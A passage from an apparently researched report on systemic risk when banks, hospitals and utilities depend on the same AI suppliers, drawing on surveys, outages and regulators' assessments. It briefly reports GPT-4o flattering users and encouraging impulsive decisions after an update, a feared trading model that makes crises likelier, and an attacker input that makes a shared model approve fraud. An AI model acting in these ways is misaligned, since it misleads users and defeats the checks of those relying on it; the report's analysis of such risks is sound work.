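An operator needs more than a contract with a second supplier before that supplier's model can take over a task. Prompts written for one model may work worse on another, so someone has to adapt them in advance and check the results. An exit plan, the operator's procedure for leaving a supplier, should therefore include a tested second set of prompts, permission to send the data to the second supplier and enough reserved computing capacity. The simplest convincing test is to run a day's real work on the backup. An untested plan is weak evidence that the operator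 can switch models, because it may omit a connection between the model and the operator's other software.

Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey had deep knowledge of their in-house systems, but only 24 percent had it for bought ones, and 81 percent relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. More than half struggled to apply their usual model-risk methods to vendors' models. To replace a model, a bank needs to know exactly what the current system does for it, and contracts and assurances give only limited help with that. It doesn't need to understand how the model works internally, because it can test any replacement on old cases with known outcomes, so the 24 percent figure doesn't measure how many firms could switch.

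Firms also have limited control over when a bought model changes. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium said that vendors often introduce updates at short notice, and that firms can see little of a model's design, its update schedule or changes in its performance. A backup that once matched the main model may no longer match it after an update. Only around half of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, so many could be slow to notice that either model had become worse.

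The consortium's members also discussed how, if a widely used AI service fails, there may not be enough computing capacity and expert help for everyone who needs them. No single firm's exit plan can overcome this shortage. Suppose one supplier handles 60 percent of all requests and two rivals handle 20 percent each, and each rival can expand by a quarter at short notice. Together they can absorb 10 percentage points of the 60, leaving five-sixths of the displaced requests unserved. The failed supplier's customers may all have tested their exit plans successfully, because each ran its test when the others weren't trying to switch. Measuring substitutability one firm at a time therefore overstates how easily customers could switch during a large shared outage.

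The FSB's suggested indicator, which compares prices and benchmark scores, helps rule out substitutes, since a model that is far worse or ten times as expensive probably isn't one. If two models score about the same, an operator still has to find out whether it can move its own work between them, and how fast. If the problem is a wrong answer rather than an outage, the second model may give the same wrong answer.

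### Does a competitive market already solve the problem?

The technology trade body techUK argued in November 2026 that UK finance can keep control of its technology without owning it, because capability, control and a choice of suppliers matter more than ownership. Its report, which Wraight describes, is mainly about growth and sovereignty, but someone could use the same reasoning to argue that competition between developers already protects operators from depending on one model.

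There is some evidence that newcomers can still enter the market, so operators unhappy with their supplier's prices or quality have alternatives. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, became widely known around the start of 2025. Soon afterwards, 15 percent of the financial firms in the CCAF survey were using its models, compared with 11 percent for Amazon's, which it had overtaken. The FSB also notes that new developers specialising in open-weight models have entered the market, and that cheaper models that perform well have become available.

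However, competition hasn't spread operators evenly across suppliers. Many new models appeared between 2022 and 2024, yet the top three suppliers' share in the UK survey rose from 18 to 44 percent. The surveys don't show why, but a likely reason is that competition gives every operator the same incentive to choose whichever model is currently best. Most operators may therefore depend on the leader even if the leader changes from year to year. Frequent shifts in market share are good evidence of competition, but the risk of common-mode failure can stay high throughout.

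Competition also puts pressure on a supplier over months, as customers compare products and renew or end their contracts, whereas an outage does its damage in hours. A bank that is free to change suppliers next quarter may be unable to do so during an outage.

Competition between models also does not change the infrastructure they run on, so a bank that switches models but keeps the same cloud provider gains no protection from that provider's failure. The FSB notes that a company selling both models and infrastructure has considerable control over computing power, data storage and access to models.

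Open-weight models are the strongest part of the case for competition, since an operator can keep a copy that no developer can change or withdraw. Among traditional financial institutions, 20 percent used models from Meta and 10 percent used models from DeepSeek, though the survey doesn't show whether they ran those models themselves or through a cloud company. An open-weight model on the operator's own machines would be a sound backup against an outage if the operator had bought enough machines in advance, but machines that sit idle most of the year are expensive. Much of the benefit would go to other firms, as with the second cloud provider that Asensio and colleagues modelled, so competition alone gives each firm too little reason to pay for the backup.

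In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms rated critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected it to be one within the next one to three years.

### What the surveys miss

Some authorities told the FSB that firms classify modified outside models inconsistently, with some reporting them as "third-party" and others as "internally developed".

In the UK figures, generative AI accounted for 56 percent of all systems in 2026, but firms classed only 39 percent of all systems as bought. Even if every bought system were generative, at least 17 percent of all systems would be generative AI that firms regard as their own. Some firms may have trained their own models, but training a leading model costs far more than most banks would spend, and in the CCAF survey 63 percent of financial firms had internal workflows built on outside foundation models. The 39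 percent figure therefore probably understates the share of systems that would stop working or go wrong if another company's model did.

Supplier lists have a similar problem. A bank that investigates fraud with SymphonyAI's Sensa Copilot might name SymphonyAI, Microsoft or OpenAI as its supplier, and any of these answers would be reasonable. If ten banks buy from ten different software vendors that all call the same model, a survey may record ten suppliers and no concentration. This error usually makes concentration look lower than it is.

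Surveys can also overstate how much firms depend on the same model. Two firms that both name OpenAI may use different models, because CCAF's category includes both GPT and Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Even two firms that both use GPT may run different versions, which may not share a flaw. A better indicator, which the FSB lists under its heading for correlated markets, is the number of institutions that use each widely used pre-trained model.

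Few surveys establish whether a failure would matter. Of the authorities that answered the FSB's questions, many ask firms whether they use outside AI, but only a few ask how critical it is. The FSB doubts that a survey could settle this, because the answer depends on how the AI fits into each firm's operations and on how many other firms rely on the same supplier, model or training data. A firm responding to a survey knows how it uses the AI itself, but not how many others share those dependencies.

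More detailed questions would help, but they may discourage firms from responding. Some authorities recommended asking fewer questions, and one attributed a very high response rate to a simple form. A short form could still ask, for each important system, which model version it uses, whose cloud it runs on, and when the firm last did the work without it. Many firms would have to ask their vendors the first two questions, which would be useful in itself.

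Fewer than half of the authorities collect these data every year, and none collects them more often, although developers may replace a model several times a year. According to CCAF, only a fraction of regulators collect information on outside AI dependencies, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

### Hospitals, electricity and water

These surveys cover financial firms, so their percentages don't apply to hospitals or utilities. Some hospitals use OpenAI's models through the same Azure service as banks do, but the 76 percent figure is not evidence of how many hospitals use OpenAI. The FSB's indicators are easier to adapt to those sectors than the percentages are, though each needs some adjustment.

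The UK definition of materiality would suit hospitals and utilities badly because it refers to solvency and financial performance. A hospital's medication alerts could fail for a week without much effect on its accounts. A better test would be how long patients can safely go without the service or, for a water company, how long the water would keep flowing and stay safe to drink without it.

Counting hospitals' contracts with AI developers would be a poor way to measure concentration, because many hospitals get their AI through their medical record software. Suppose 30 hospitals in a region use one record vendor and 10 use another. A list of contracts would show two suppliers, but if both vendors call the same model, all 40 hospitals depend on it. An authority could discover this by asking the two vendors, without surveying the hospitals, so hospitals may be easier to monitor than banks in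 this respect.

A hospital usually can't change the model inside its record software, even if a better one is available at the same price, but the vendor can. Changing the model could restore service at all 30 of the vendor's hospitals at once, or give them all the same new fault. An exit plan for the model is therefore mostly the vendor's job. Each hospital's own plan should cover working without the tool, for example by having enough staff who can still write the letters and sort the messages themselves.

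For electricity and water companies, the most important distinction is between office work and operations. If a model that drafts replies to customers stops for a day, letters go unanswered. A model that forecasts demand, schedules pumps or advises control-room staff affects the service much more directly. In UK finance, operations and IT is the largest area of AI use, at about 31 percent of systems, but the category there mostly covers running computers and internal processes. A utility that reported "operations" as its main use of AI could mean its help desk or its pumps, so a survey that used the banks' categories would not separate office work from running the service.

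## Outages, faulty updates and withdrawn access

Incidents are the only evidence of what happens to operators when a shared supplier fails, since surveys can show only how many operators share one. The best-documented cases come from security software, medical billing and cloud computing. AI models have also broken down, got worse without warning and become unavailable for legal reasons, but suppliers have published much less about how this affected their customers.

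### The file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against hackers. It runs deep inside Windows and starts early so it can stop malicious programs that launch before ordinary software does. To keep up with new kinds of attack, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules separately from software releases. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows crash.

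CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. One type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months, because every rule of that type, including those in the tests, accepted anything in the 21st field. The July file contained the first rule that checked for a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

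CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many others were already crashing and restarting in a loop. Ten days later, about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's figure that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. It still disrupted hospitals, airlines and other services, probably because large organisations are much more likely than households to buy CrowdStrike's software. A regulator who measured concentration by share of Windows machines would therefore have underestimated CrowdStrike's importance.

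A hospital that assessed Falcon in June 2024 would have seen no sign of the mismatch. CrowdStrike's own automatic checker also missed it, because it was built on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values. The company then released the file without testing it on a small group of machines.

### The company between hospitals and insurers

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, carries claims, payments and checks of insurance coverage between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024, the ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of its systems.

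The best figures on the harm come from the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024), a survey that nearly 1,000 hospitals answered between 9 and 12 March. Of these hospitals, 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care and 94 percent reported financial effects. Nearly 40 percent said patients had difficulty getting care because insurers were slow to process requests, such as those for advance approval of a treatment.

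The loss of an administrative service therefore harmed patients. A hospital that ranked its suppliers by how directly they were involved in patient care would probably have put this one near the bottom.

The attack also hurt cash flow at 82 percent of hospitals. Of these, more than a third said it affected over half of their revenue, and nearly 60 percent put the effect at $1 million a day or more. The American Hospital Association later explained that the damage depended partly on a hospital's cash reserves and whether it had other vendors.

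Switching to another company was difficult or very difficult for 67 percent of hospitals, and 81 percent found their workarounds only somewhat successful. The survey doesn't show whether switching would have been easier if only one hospital had needed to do it, so it can't separate the harm of a shared failure from the harm of any long failure. The percentages may also be too high, since hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer and the association represents hospitals. Even so, no other case described here has such direct evidence that losing one shared supplier affected patients at hundreds of hospitals.

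### A cloud outage that outlasted its cause

Many programs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) keep their data in a database service called DynamoDB. Three copies of a small program keep the database's internet address up to date. Each runs in a separate group of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

Late on 19 October 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, one copy of the software that manages addresses for the DynamoDB database was running unusually slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this copy wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. A second copy was clearing out old lists at that moment and deleted the one the first had just put into use. This left the database without an address, so nothing could connect to it. AWS ran more than one copy to protect against the failure of any one of them, but this fault could happen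 only because two were working at once.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its record of which ones it controlled. When the database came back, the system tried to check in with a huge number of servers, but the attempts expired before it could finish them, and queuing new ones slowed it further. AWS had no procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively until the queue cleared.

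In this real example, harm grew faster than the number of failures, although the failures were among servers, not operators. The management system routinely handles servers, but it couldn't handle so many at once.

Customers' existing servers kept running, and those who kept a copy of their database in another region could still use that copy. But some customers elsewhere depended on Northern Virginia without having chosen it. For the first hour and a half, users of Amazon's Redshift data service in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift checked those logins in Northern Virginia. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Customers could not open a support case with AWS for almost three hours.

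The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* that a major cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms and showed how heavily the UK sector depends on a few providers. It does not identify the affected firms or give figures for customers or payments. It also does not name the cloud provider, though the month matches that of the AWS outage. The technical side of the AWS outage is therefore much better documented than its effect on banks.

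### When the models stop answering

OpenAI had one of the longest well-documented model outages on 9 and 10 June 2025. A daily automatic update to the operating system restarted a network program on many of the company's servers, which then lost their connections. OpenAI reported that at the worst point about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed, along with about 25 percent of requests through the API, which other companies' products use. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers.

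Since three-quarters of API requests still succeeded at the worst point, a product that retried failed requests may have kept working. If failures were random, three attempts in a row would all fail only about once in 64 times. But retrying doesn't help if a customer's requests keep going to the same broken servers, and if every customer retries, the working servers get even busier.

Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes Claude's disruption on 27 March 2026 to a network problem between parts of Anthropic's system. Error rates returned to normal after almost seven hours, and Anthropic declared the incident over after nine and a half. The disruption affected the public website, the API and Claude for Government. Anthropic's first notice concerned its Opus model, but more than four hours later the smaller Sonnet model was also failing. An operator that had switched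 from Opus to Sonnet that morning would have gained some time, but Sonnet was not an independent backup.

Both outages fell largely within the British working day. In London time, the worst of OpenAI's fell between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., Anthropic's ran from 7 a.m. to 4.30 p.m., and the AWS failure began just before 8 a.m. When a supplier in California schedules automatic changes for the night, they run during the European working day.

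Shorter incidents have affected some routes to a model more than others. On 18 November 2025, a network company that OpenAI uses released a faulty configuration, and for about three hours OpenAI's websites returned errors to some users. The API kept working, so a clinician who used ChatGPT in a browser might have lost access while hospital record software that used the API was unaffected. The reverse happened on 24 June 2025, when a misdirected network rule made most requests to one widely used API function fail for 13 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API*. During a Claude disruption on 2 March 2026, most complaints were about logging in, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) reports that some API functions also failed.

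Outages can also cluster. On 25 July 2026, error rates rose across OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days. A deployment assessment that treats each day's outage risk as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of such a week.

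The longest listed incident may not be the worst. *Claude / Anthropic outage* (2026), published by NoCrash, a company that sells outage alerts, describes a Claude incident that stayed open from 7 to 13 October 2026. It doesn't give the cause or the share of requests that failed. If 1 percent of requests failed throughout, that would equal about an hour and a half of complete outage.

None of these accounts names a bank, hospital or utility that lost a service. The closest evidence of a wider effect is the research the FSB cited, which linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading.

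### Answers that got worse without stopping

In August 2025, some of Claude's answers began to get worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three bugs that Anthropic later found in the systems that run the models. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on one type of chip, corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week. The third, in the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

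Anthropic was slow to detect its bugs. According to its *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug started on 5 August, but the company did not open an incident until early September, about four weeks later. The bug affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share rose from 29 August. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs. By contrast, alarms went off at once when OpenAI's servers lost their connections in June.

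The bugs were hard to diagnose partly because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. They caused different symptoms on different chips at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Using several kinds of chip can stop a chip-specific fault from reaching every request, but here it also gave engineers more systems to check. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered publicly whether the flexibility was worth it.

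These bugs are the clearest public example of a shared silent failure in a leading model, because products built on the API could have received degraded answers during the same weeks. Nobody has published how many hospitals or banks received degraded answers, or whether any acted on them.

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

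The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

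OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that products built on the API also changed. An over-agreeable model would still be a risk for operators. A fraud investigator who suggests that a transfer is probably innocent needs a model that will disagree when the evidence suggests fraud. If the model agreed too readily, it would strengthen what investigators at many banks already believed, and because their beliefs differ, the resulting mistakes could look unrelated.

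### Losing access by decision

An operator can lose access to a model that still works. The US Department of Defense used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September).

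Courts have ruled differently on different parts of the dispute. In August a federal judge in California found that the department's supply-chain-risk label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government had also ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do unrelated business with it. The judge blocked those measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

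In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

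A decision like this is a shared cause of failure because one order applies to many users, however well each has prepared for technical faults. Running Claude on a second cloud doesn't help, since the order covers the model wherever it runs. A contractor may also have to check whether its other software calls Claude.

An outage comes without notice and usually ends within a day, whereas the Pentagon's order gave up to 180 days' notice but had no end date. Six months is enough for a well-prepared user to switch, but perhaps not for all users at once. Suppose each of 50 contractors needs specialists for 60 days to move its work to another model, and there are enough specialists for ten contractors at a time. The last group would finish after 300 days. Users would also move to the remaining suppliers, which would make the next outage at one of those suppliers worse.

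Commercial decisions can have the same effect. A developer may raise its prices, retire a model, leave a country or restrict who can use a new product. In mid-2026 British banks were waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding security weaknesses in software. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN quoted Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government adviser on AI, in *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026). She said that only a few institutions, mainly British branches of American banks, had access, and that large domestic banks had no clear timetable for getting it. Anthropic replied that it was gradually opening the model to institutions outside the United States.

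The banks without Mythos shared a gap in their defences while they waited for access, though they had never had the service and so didn't lose it. If attackers with a comparable tool had found a flaw in widely used banking software, these banks would have been less likely to find and fix it first. Nobody has reported an attack that succeeded for this reason.

Rees wanted Britain to build its own models and infrastructure. That would reduce the risk from decisions made abroad, but if every British bank used the same domestic model, a fault in it would affect them all.

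### Would trying updates on a few users first have helped?

In a staged rollout, a supplier sends a change to a small group of users, waits, and sends it to more only if nothing has gone wrong. CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for its detection files after the July 2024 crash. A staged rollout would almost certainly have helped then, because the failure was immediate and obvious. If the file had first gone to 1 percent of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

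Staging would also have limited OpenAI's June 2025 outage, which began when an automatic update reached many servers. OpenAI turned off automatic daily updates on those machines, and after the routing mistake two weeks later it promised staged rollouts for network changes. No new update set off the AWS failure, however. The fault was already in the software and appeared only when two programs happened to interfere with each other.

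A supplier can detect a crash without checking a model's answers, but a staged rollout catches silent failures only as well as the supplier measures them. OpenAI tried its over-agreeable model on a small group and released it partly because the group approved of it. Even with the right measurement, detecting a small change requires checking many answers. If an update raised the share of wrong answers from 2 to 3 percent, the supplier would need to check about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test. A supplier with millions of requests a day has enough answers, but it may not know which are wrong.

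Suppliers should also consider which customers are in the first group to receive an update. If it contains all the hospitals in one city, a bad update can close them all while affecting very few customers overall. It would be safer to include no more than one or two hospitals from each region. Security updates complicate this, because every hour of testing leaves the remaining customers exposed to the attack that the update is meant to stop.

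### Keeping the same model version

An operator may also be able to keep using a fixed version of a model until it has tested the next one, which would protect it against unexpected changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name, and didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

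Using a fixed model version wouldn't have protected anyone against Anthropic's bugs in August 2025, because the models hadn't changed. An operator that used the same version of Sonnet 4 all month could still get worse answers when a request reached a faulty server. To notice this, the operator would have to send the model a set of test questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. These tests also help detect changes that the supplier doesn't disclose.

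The CrowdStrike crash exposed a similar gap, because customers that delayed new releases of the Falcon software still received the detection files through a separate channel. Only a release from before February 2024 would have lacked the mismatch. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where to install the files too. For AI products, the equivalent would be control over the vendor's prompts, filters and retrieved documents as well as the model version.

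Developers eventually retire fixed versions of their models, and every operator using the same version then has to move by the same date. This is much better than a sudden change, because each operator can test the new version while the old one is running. The members of the Bank of England's AI consortium who complained of short notice would gain the most from a guaranteed overlap of a few months.

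### Going back to manual work

Switching to manual work protects against the widest range of causes of failure, including legal orders, but the hospitals that lost access to Change Healthcare were still struggling with their workarounds three weeks later.

Backlogs prolong the disruption after a system returns. If staff can do 60 percent of the normal work by hand, a ten-day outage leaves them four days' work behind. With 10 percent spare capacity once the system is back, they need another 40 days to catch up. The backlog from a one-day outage would take only four days to clear. A hospital that practises working by hand for an afternoon therefore learns little about how it would cope with a month-long failure.

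Staff may also find that their fallback depends on the failed supplier. A bank whose app failed in the AWS outage of 20 October 2025 might have told customers to phone, but if its call centre also ran on AWS, some callers would have heard silence. The CrowdStrike crash disabled entire computers, so staff who wanted to work without one particular program may have had no working computer. Operators could check for this by listing what the manual procedure needs, such as phones, printed forms, logins and patient lists, and finding out who supplies each item.

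When a model fails silently, somebody has to decide to stop using it, and that decision can itself do harm. Members of the Bank of England's consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. If many banks received the same warning about a model and switched it off in the same hour, they could turn a modest rise in errors into a shared outage. A bank could reduce this risk by switching off the least important uses first and having staff check a sample of the outputs from the rest.

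### The case that nobody has documented

Suppliers' own accounts show that a single fault can stop a leading model for many users at once, or make its answers worse for weeks. None of the incidents described here shows the same wrong output from one model harming many banks, hospitals or utilities at the same time. The documented harm to operators occurred when services from suppliers of other technology stopped, not when they gave wrong answers.

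This absence is stronger evidence that no such case has occurred if such cases would usually become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one has already happened. If public reports would reveal 95 percent of such cases, finding none should lower that estimate to about 5 percent. If reports would reveal only 20 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

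The lower figure is probably more accurate for silent failures. Suppliers publish what broke and when, but seldom who was harmed. BTW Media examined an OpenAI incident whose official record listed 18 affected components. OpenAI hadn't published the error rate, the duration for each customer or the share of requests that succeeded, so nobody outside the company could work out from the component count how much harm the incident caused.

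Operators have even less reason to publish faults. A hospital that finds a wrong sentence in a patient's letter may correct it and blame the clinician who approved it. A bank that discovers it missed a fraud may blame its own settings, and is unlikely to want criminals to know. If either complains to its software vendor, the complaint may never reach the developer, let alone another operator with the same problem. Incident-reporting rules could connect such complaints, but only if the reports name the model and version.

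The absence of reported cases is stronger evidence against dramatic failures than against subtle ones. If a model had given fifty hospitals the same dangerous dose for the same drug in one week, doctors, pharmacists or patients' families would probably have noticed, and journalists would have written about it. A slight rise in missed fraud across many banks would be much easier to overlook. Financial institutions have also made limited use of generative AI in critical functions, so even a serious flaw may have had few opportunities to cause widespread harm.

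## Assessments by central banks and insurers

Nobody has documented a case where one model's wrong output harmed many operators at once, so anyone assessing that risk has to reason without a past example. Central banks and insurers both assess risk across many organisations, which no single operator can do. Central banks look for ways many financial firms could get into trouble together, and insurers have to pay when many customers claim together. Their publications combine facts about how firms use AI with predictions about what might go wrong, and there is much less evidence for the predictions.

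### What the FSB and the Bank of England observed

*The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Financial Stability Board, 2024) identifies four weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and models or data that firms can't properly check. Its evidence for the first is good, because the markets for AI chips, cloud services and pre-trained models are highly concentrated.

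The Financial Stability Board (FSB) expected common models and data to make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike, which could deepen a market crisis. Its evidence for this was limited, because it lacked comprehensive data on what firms used AI for, and the uses it did find were mostly in internal operations and compliance.

The FSB also described how models could come to share the same weakness. Developers may run short of good real data and train new models on data that older models produced. If they keep doing this, the data contain less and less information about extreme cases. Banks that rely on such models could then all be weakest at judging rare events, where mistakes do the most damage.

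The Bank of England set out its view in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). The table separates what the Bank observed at the time from what it feared could happen.

| Area | What the Bank observed | What it feared | What could offset this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending and insurance | AI in credit risk management was still in its infancy overall, but insurers widely used it to set prices | Many firms misjudge the same risk | More accurate measurement of risk |
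| Trading | Firms used established methods such as decision trees, and autonomous AI trading did not seem widespread | Firms hold similar positions and sell together in a crisis | Better risk management, and investments tailored to each client |
| AI suppliers | Firms relied on outside suppliers, especially for the most complex models | An outage stops urgent payments at many firms | Widely available open-source models |
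| Cyberattacks | Firms ranked cyberattacks near the top of their concerns | Attackers exploit a weakness in a model that many firms use | AI that helps to detect attacks |

Suppliers were the only area in which the Bank could cite a shared failure that had already interrupted important services. The CrowdStrike crash had caused temporary outages in banking and payments. Ransomware attacks on financial firms and their suppliers had not affected financial stability, but the Bank thought they showed how trouble at one firm can disrupt others.

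One of the feared failures, a supplier's outage, could happen with existing technology. The Bank also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, but this would require far more autonomy than firms were giving their trading systems in 2025.

### From a shared flaw to a shortage of credit

The Bank's lending example is its clearest case of a silent failure that causes large total losses. In it, many banks build their credit models with the same open-source component or data library, which contains an unnoticed error. The error makes the banks underestimate the same risk, so they lend too much to the wrong borrowers and charge them too little. Eventually the borrowers default and several important banks lose money at once. The banks then cut back their lending to everyone, or depositors and investors lose confidence in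 banks generally.

The effect of a model's error on lending depends on how many banks rely on the model. In a simple example, ten banks each have £10 billion of loans and £1 billion of capital, and their regulator requires £1 of capital for every £10 of loans. The model predicts that 1 percent of loans will be lost, and a bank that relies on it sets its interest rates to cover that. If the bank actually loses 2 percent, the extra £100 million reduces its capital to £900 million, which supports only £9 billion of loans. If only one bank relies on the model, lending falls by about £1 billion and that bank's customers can try the other nine. If all ten do, lending falls by about £10 billion and customers have no unaffected bank to try.

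The Bank compares this with the financial crisis of 2008, when lenders and investors collectively underestimated the risk of growing debt. The crisis is good evidence that shared mispricing can lead to losses and a shortage of credit, but not that AI will cause banks to make the same mistake. In 2025 some lenders used AI to score applications and set prices, often with gradient boosting, a decision-tree technique that predates today's language models.

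The shared component in the Bank's example could also be a popular software library rather than a foundation model. An error in the library could affect models that each bank had trained on its own data, and those banks would report in a survey that they had built their models in-house.

### European assessments

Leitner, Singh and colleagues considered the question early for the ECB in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024). They wrote that operational risk and herding may increase if firms use AI widely and a few suppliers dominate the market. They added that these suppliers could become too big to fail, meaning that a government would have to rescue them. They did not claim that this had happened, and proposed new rules only if existing ones proved inadequate.

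In December 2025 the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a longer analysis, which its authors summarized in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. The analysis examines how the properties of AI interact with known sources of systemic risk. For example, banks that use similar models may end up with similar loans, and regulators have long known that common exposures are dangerous.

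The committee also treated the problem as an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A bank that picks the most popular model gets a good product, but other banks and their customers bear part of the harm from the system becoming less varied. The bank has little reason to consider that harm, however carefully it assesses its own deployment.

The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that the same technology could expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. An outage is clearly a shared risk, because it would stop one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection at the same time. It is less clear that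 firms would share wrong answers, since a model that misreads payslips may still read payment records correctly.

The ECB's assessment draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. In 2025, roughly one in five EU businesses used some form of AI, up about 6.5 percentage points from the year before. On Claude.ai, the share of task-oriented conversations in which users left the task to the model rose from 27 to 39 percent between January and August 2025. These figures show growing dependence but don't measure how many firms would make the same mistake.

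The same is true of a figure in a speech by Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, on 30 September 2026. She said that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Most of these uses involve limited autonomy, she said, though agents are starting to get more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. She also warned, based on an inference from how the models work, that firms with similar models could react in the same way.

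These warnings do not independently confirm one another. Lagarde also chairs the ESRB, the FSB cites Leitner and colleagues, and the Bank of England cites the FSB, so an error in one source could be repeated in several of the warnings.

### Why cyber risk comes first

By July 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* was calling cyber risk the most immediate concern from advanced AI and describing the other channels as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) notes that the ESRB also reported on the risks of advanced models that month.

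In August, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance officials that advanced models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more scalable, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes his warning that the risks "will not respect national borders".

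More measurements support the cyber warning than the warning about shared errors. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used a version of its Mythos model to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its usual number. The Bank acknowledges that the UK government's tests of AI attackers had no active defenders, so they don't show that a model can reliably break into a well-defended bank.

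In AI-enabled cyberattacks, attackers usually exploit weaknesses in ordinary software, so a bank that uses no AI can still be a victim. A shared model error needs no attacker, but it harms only operators that use the model, and only when they encounter the kind of case it gets wrong. Those cases may arrive months apart, whereas an attacker can strike all their targets at once.

The two risks combine when an attacker exploits a shared model. Someone who discovers an input that makes a popular model approve a fraudulent payment can send it to fifty banks in an hour. A mistake that would otherwise have been discovered slowly then causes simultaneous failures.

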